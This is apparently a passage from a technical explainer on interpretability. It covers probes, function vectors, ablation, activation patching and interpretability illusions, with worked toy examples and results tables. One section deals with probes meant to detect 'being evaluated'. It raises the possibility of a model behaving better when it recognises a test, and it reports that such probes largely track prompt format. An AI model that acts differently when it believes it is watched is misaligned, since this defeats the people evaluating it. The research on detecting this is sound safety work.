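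The clusters still don't show that the vectors encode a rule, because prompts for translation contain different words from prompts for opposites. The prompts also all used the same format, which turned out to matter. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on regression problems formed task clusters in a PCA plot with one input format but, with the format Hendel and colleagues had used, showed no sign of encoding the task.

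Larger models are also sensitive to format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined function vectors, which are similar to task vectors and are computed by summing the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. With open-ended questions, these vectors clustered by concept (such as "opposite" or "category") in two languages, but with multiple-choice questions, all the concepts fell into a single cluster.

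*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared seven concepts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a concept's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts.

A cosine between whole vectors can't show that each format has a separate code. In the shared toy code, "A, large" is (1, 3, 0) and "B, large" is (1, −3, 0). Their cosine is −0.8, although size has exactly the same code in both tasks. The right test compares differences, such as the arrow from "opposite" to "category" in each format. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which studied a different kind of concept vector, suggests that a shared shift is common. Across 1,036 pairs of concepts, ten directions contained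 71–75% of the change between two prompt formats, compared with less than 1% for random changes.

Opiełka and colleagues also built concept vectors from the attention heads whose outputs were most similar for prompts about the same concept, whatever the format. Clustering by concept is partly a result of choosing the heads this way, so what the vectors do to the model's answers is better evidence. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". They then added a vector for "opposite" and recorded which token gained the most probability:

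| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", probably the start of *sucré*, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the rule, while the concept vector had much the same effect in all three cases. The two kinds of vector came from almost entirely different heads, with only 6 of the top 100 shared in the 70B model. Across the experiments, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, so the components that encode the concept most consistently aren't the ones that contribute most to the answer.

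### Probes for "being evaluated"

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from everyday requests. But test questions usually have answer options and rigid templates, so a probe could separate the two groups by format alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose and the format of prompts separately. The study trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using real benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length. It then tested them on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on casual openings from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation:

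| Prompts | Probe trained on the first two rows | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe detected almost only format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had practically no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style. Devbunova acknowledges that this doesn't show the model lacks a code for evaluation. A probe trained on "A, large" against "B, small" fails in the same way in the shared toy code.

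The second probe's success doesn't show that such a code exists either. Each of the four kinds of prompt came from a different source, and the training and test prompts shared those sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source. The dialogue openings also contain little to suggest a test. A better experiment would train a probe only on prompts in benchmark format and test it on casual ones.

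Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical and changed only the words around it. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, then computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs by taking the difference between two average activation vectors. Directions computed for the same pair from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions for different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

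Even that figure includes pairs of directions that share one of their two descriptions. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to a part common to every wording, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share neither description. Some of each direction is shared, but most of it depends on the phrasing. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording.

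In the usual test set for these probes, the evaluation items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the other items are real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions that contained no information about evaluation by randomly flipping the labels used to compute them. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores published for the real ones.

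### How different were the training and test data?

Truth in simple statements has passed the hardest tests so far. A probe transferred between sums and statements about cities in the middle to late layers, even though the two differ in wording, subject and the knowledge they require. The probe failed on counting and sycophancy, which is informative because these change how the model arrives at an answer as well as the topic.

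The probe for the hidden context passed an easier test, in which the invented words changed but every trial had the same layout, the same two answers and the same two rewards. A harder test would train the probe on this layout and then use it on sessions written as ordinary sentences or in another language. The results for function vectors give some reason to expect that the probe would be less accurate there.

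The evidence is weakest for "being evaluated", because the original probe followed the format when the format changed. The near-zero scores for negated statements have a similar cause. In both cases, a simpler property matched the label perfectly in the training data, and the researchers exposed it by testing on data where the match was reversed. The probes would have scored high on new data with the same match.

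## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

If a truth probe trained on sums also works on statements about cities, this shows that the layer has a common code for truth, but later layers may not use that code. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answers.

### Codes that the task didn't need

Belinkov points out that researchers train a probe separately from the network, so its score contains no information about how the network produces its outputs. The experiment he ran with two colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows why this matters. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of networks, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the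 task. For comparison, they trained the same designs on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%:

| Network | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, average over words | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent network, final state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

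Much of the information came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When the networks started with random word vectors, the probes scored only 61% to 64%, but the choice of training set again made little difference.

If a network inherits its encoding of a variable from its word vectors, that encoding existed before the network learned any task, so it may well have the same format in every task. The variable could then have a high CCGP and parallelism score without affecting any of the network's answers.

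A network can also encode a feature that is irrelevant to its task. In an artificial task, networks judged whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded the "c" less clearly but did the task just as well, so networks may encode it partly because they have spare capacity.

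### Removing, adding and swapping

In an intervention, a researcher runs the network up to some layer, changes the activation vector h, and lets the later layers continue from the changed version. Let d be a direction of length 1 that encodes the variable. The simplest change is to remove it, which researchers call ablation:

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

This sets the position along d to zero. In the shared toy code, it moves "A, large" from (1, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 0), halfway between large and small. If zero isn't a normal value along d, the researcher can use the average position instead.

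Addition, often called steering, pushes every vector the same way:

h′ = h + cd.

With c = 2, "A, small" moves from (−1, 3, 0) to (1, 3, 0), the position of "A, large". The researcher has to choose c, and a large value can push the activations far outside the range the network normally produces.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, avoids this choice by taking the new value from a second input:

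h′ = h + (h_source·d − h·d)d.

Copying the position along direction d from one input's hidden activation into another's changes only that position, and the new value is one the network produced. If d encodes size and the network uses it, copying the value from a large input into a small one should shift the output toward what the network would produce if the input were large.

### Changing task B with a direction from task A

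For a shared variable, the decisive test is to find d using only task A, copy a value from task A into an input from task B, and check whether the answer changes as the variable predicts. In the toy codes, the direction found in task A is the first coordinate. Copying its value from "A, large" into "B, small" gives:

| Code | "B, small" before | After | Condition it now matches |
|---|---|---|---|
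| Shared | (−1, −3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) | "B, large" |
| Separate | (0, −3, −1) | (1, −3, −1) | None |
| Reversed | (1, −3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) | Still "B, small" |

Only the shared code produces the answer for "large". With separate codes, the copy doesn't change the answer if the later layers use only the third coordinate to judge size in task B. With the reversed code, it would turn "B, large" into "B, small".

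Both the direction and the copied value have to come from task A. Swapping the first coordinate between "B, large" and "B, small" would flip the answer in the reversed code too, because the copied value already has task B's sign. That swap tests whether both tasks use the same axis, but not whether they use it with the same sign.

Copying can also fail for a shared direction if the tasks have different averages. In the earlier example, task B added 5 to the first coordinate, so a copied value of 1 would replace a value that is normally 4 or 6. Adding the arrow from "small" to "large" in task A works better, because it adds 2 and changes task B's "small" value of 4 to its "large" value of 6.

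It helps if the tasks call for different responses, because if both answers are the word "large", the direction may only make that word more likely. If large calls for the left button in task A and the right button in task B, a size direction from task A should produce "right" in task B, while a direction for the left button would produce "left". The researcher should also try random directions, with changes of the same magnitude, and check that answers that don't depend on size stay the same.

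Opiełka and colleagues came close to this test when they took a vector for "opposite" from multiple-choice prompts and used it to make a model more likely to answer an open-ended prompt with an opposite. The lower CCGP on monkeys' error trials is weaker evidence of use because it is only a correlation. Training a language model to have parallel coding directions changes its code, so it doesn't test whether the model used the code it already had.

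### Why removing one direction doesn't test necessity

Researchers often test whether a network needs a variable by removing a probe's direction and measuring how much worse the network gets at its task. *Refit the Probe* (June 2026) shows that the variable is usually still in the layer after this removal, so researchers can't conclude from a large drop in performance that the network needs the variable, or from no drop that it doesn't.

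The study trained small networks with four layers of 128 units. One task was to track whether a string so far contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), and another was to track how deeply brackets were nested. After removing a probe's direction, the experimenters trained a new probe on what remained. In a transformer, the new probe predicted bracket depth perfectly, as the old one had. In Mamba, a different kind of sequence network, probe accuracy on parity was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after. Yet removing the direction reduced the bracket transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, while no parity network lost more than 5%.

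The paper explains this with a layer that stores a variable y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The network fails if its later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second.

For a variable with two values, removing the direction from one class mean to the other makes the means equal. Logistic regression then can't find the variable, as in the earlier example of a ring around a point. In the layer (y, y), this direction runs along both coordinates, so removing it erases both copies of y. A probe's weights usually point in a different direction because they also account for the noise, and removing that direction instead leaves the means unequal.

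The paper's own remedy is iterative nullspace projection, which removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes that one's direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. The experimenters then delete all these directions in the running network. In the table, 100% means that performance fell to chance:

| Task and network | Directions removed (average) | Drop | Drop with random directions |
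|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

The parity results are less informative than they look because they come from the last layer. Parity is the answer itself there, and the usual linear output stage requires it to be linearly readable, so deleting it almost guarantees a large drop. The bracket result with 32 directions is better evidence because it comes from the transformer's first layer and the random control did little damage. With 100 directions, the control shows that the deletion destroys much besides bracket depth.

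One of the four Mamba networks trained on parity was an exception. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe reached only 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may still have encoded parity in a nonlinear form.

A probe can do best in one layer while interference does the most damage in another. In Pythia-160M, a language model that the experimenters trained further on brackets, the probe did best in layer 11. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage in layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points.

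Ablation can also test whether two tasks share a code for size if the researcher finds the directions in task A and removes them in task B. Performance in B should fall if the code is shared, but it would also fall with the reversed code. Distinguishing these two cases still requires copying a value from A to B.

### Parts behind the probe and parts behind the answer

A probe's score and a model's answer can depend on largely different parts of the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, a study from August, traced both in two small language models. They replaced some of the models' components with networks that do roughly the same job using a small number of active features, which makes it possible to trace each feature's contribution. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the score of the next token. They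 then removed three sets of features from Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truth score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found only through the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Found only through the output | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Found through both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features found only through the probe cut the probe's score by more than half without changing the next token in any prompt. The contrast between these two effects was weaker for truth. In Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result was similar, but removing the probe-only features for truth did not change even the probe's score, so that comparison cannot show whether the model used them.

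Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and producing a token depend on separable mechanisms. But part of the contrast comes from how they sorted the features. The probe-only set excludes every feature that the tracing linked to the next token, so we should expect removing the set to have little effect on that token. A model might also use toxicity to choose a word several tokens later, which this test would miss.

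If the model uses the concept to choose the next token, the evidence should be in the third set of features, which contribute to both the probe's output and the token. Removing these features changed the token in 38% of toxicity prompts and 67% of truth prompts. But a feature can contribute to both for separate reasons, so these changes don't prove that the concept itself affected the token.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

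A changed answer doesn't prove that the network uses the variable either, because the intervention may have made the network do something it never normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swapping coordinates between activation vectors can easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose a layer's activation vectors fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations in real models. Such a change is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

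*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a three-unit example of a misleading swap. For an input x, the hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, even though neither unit in that direction normally carries the input to the output.

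They found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is "Mary", and the model relies on which name came first to find it. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the answer in the intended way. They tried it on the units inside one processing block, called an MLP, and on the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. A loss of 100% means that the swap wiped out the model's average preference for the right name:

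| What they swapped | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All units in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Without the ignored part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine.

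Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that in the three-unit network, the obviously genuine direction, h₃ alone, keeps only 20% of its effect in the same test, while the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%. This calculation leaves the remaining vectors shorter than length 1. If they are rescaled to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say the original code does, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the 20% figure. Their broader point still holds, because neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction in this network.

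They also object that a 46.7% loss of preference flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same function, so one of them can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

The first row of the GPT-2 table is better evidence for an illusion than the disputed test. Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, so the learned direction had an effect that the complete set of activations did not. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between two inputs' activation vectors and w the direction that raises the output fastest. For small changes, swapping along d changes the output by

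(w·d)(d·Δ),

and swapping the whole vector changes it by w·Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1, but swapping along the direction midway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. The remaining direction has an effect of −0.21, which the partial swap leaves out. If w = (0, 1), the whole swap does nothing, yet the midway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the same kind of effect as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

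DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned from film reviews moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the full effect instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

The test from task A to task B avoids this particular problem if d comes from a probe or from class means, because d was not trained to change the answers in B. The effect should still be no larger than the effect of swapping the whole vector between "B, large" and "B, small".

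It is less clear how often hidden pathways cause trouble in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through a planted pathway. Checking whether the changed activations looked natural didn't help separate these successes from genuine ones. In a task about "he" and "she", successes through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. When DAS could use the most visible kinds of pathway, those pathways dominated 81% to 100% of its successes in this task.

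A better check was to keep the later units within their normal ranges and see whether the effect survived. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. With this check, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement were suspicious in one setting, but in that setting they had deliberately barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the genuine code.

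### A variable that no probe can read

A system can use a variable without ever making it readable. Suppose someone wants a computer to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. They add a secret number to each, say 9 and 5, and keep only the last digits, 2 and 9. The computer adds these and keeps the last digit of 11, which is 1. The secret numbers add up to 14, so the person subtracts 4 from 1, counting backwards from 0 to 9, and gets 7. If they pick new secret numbers at random each time, the disguised digits reveal nothing about the originals, so any probe trained on them would perform at chance.

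Homomorphic encryption allows any combination of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that a system's computations can differ greatly from what its internal states seem to contain. A system that computes this way can use a variable at every step, but PCA, t-SNE and ordinary probes would not reveal it. Failing to find a variable therefore can't prove that a system doesn't use it.

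An interchange intervention could still succeed. If a researcher copied an encrypted number from one computation into another that used the same key, the decrypted answer would change correctly, even if the researcher couldn't read the number. The researcher would need to know where the system stores the number and copy all of it, since a single direction would be meaningless.

The example doesn't show that trained networks encrypt their variables this way. Computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push brains and networks towards simpler codes. A network's answer must also be in a form the last layer can use, so only variables from intermediate steps could stay encrypted throughout.

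A more likely problem is that researchers never test the right variable, because they usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose which variables to change, and these methods can miss it. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong change to one variable can overwhelm the effects of others, making that variable look like the only one that matters.
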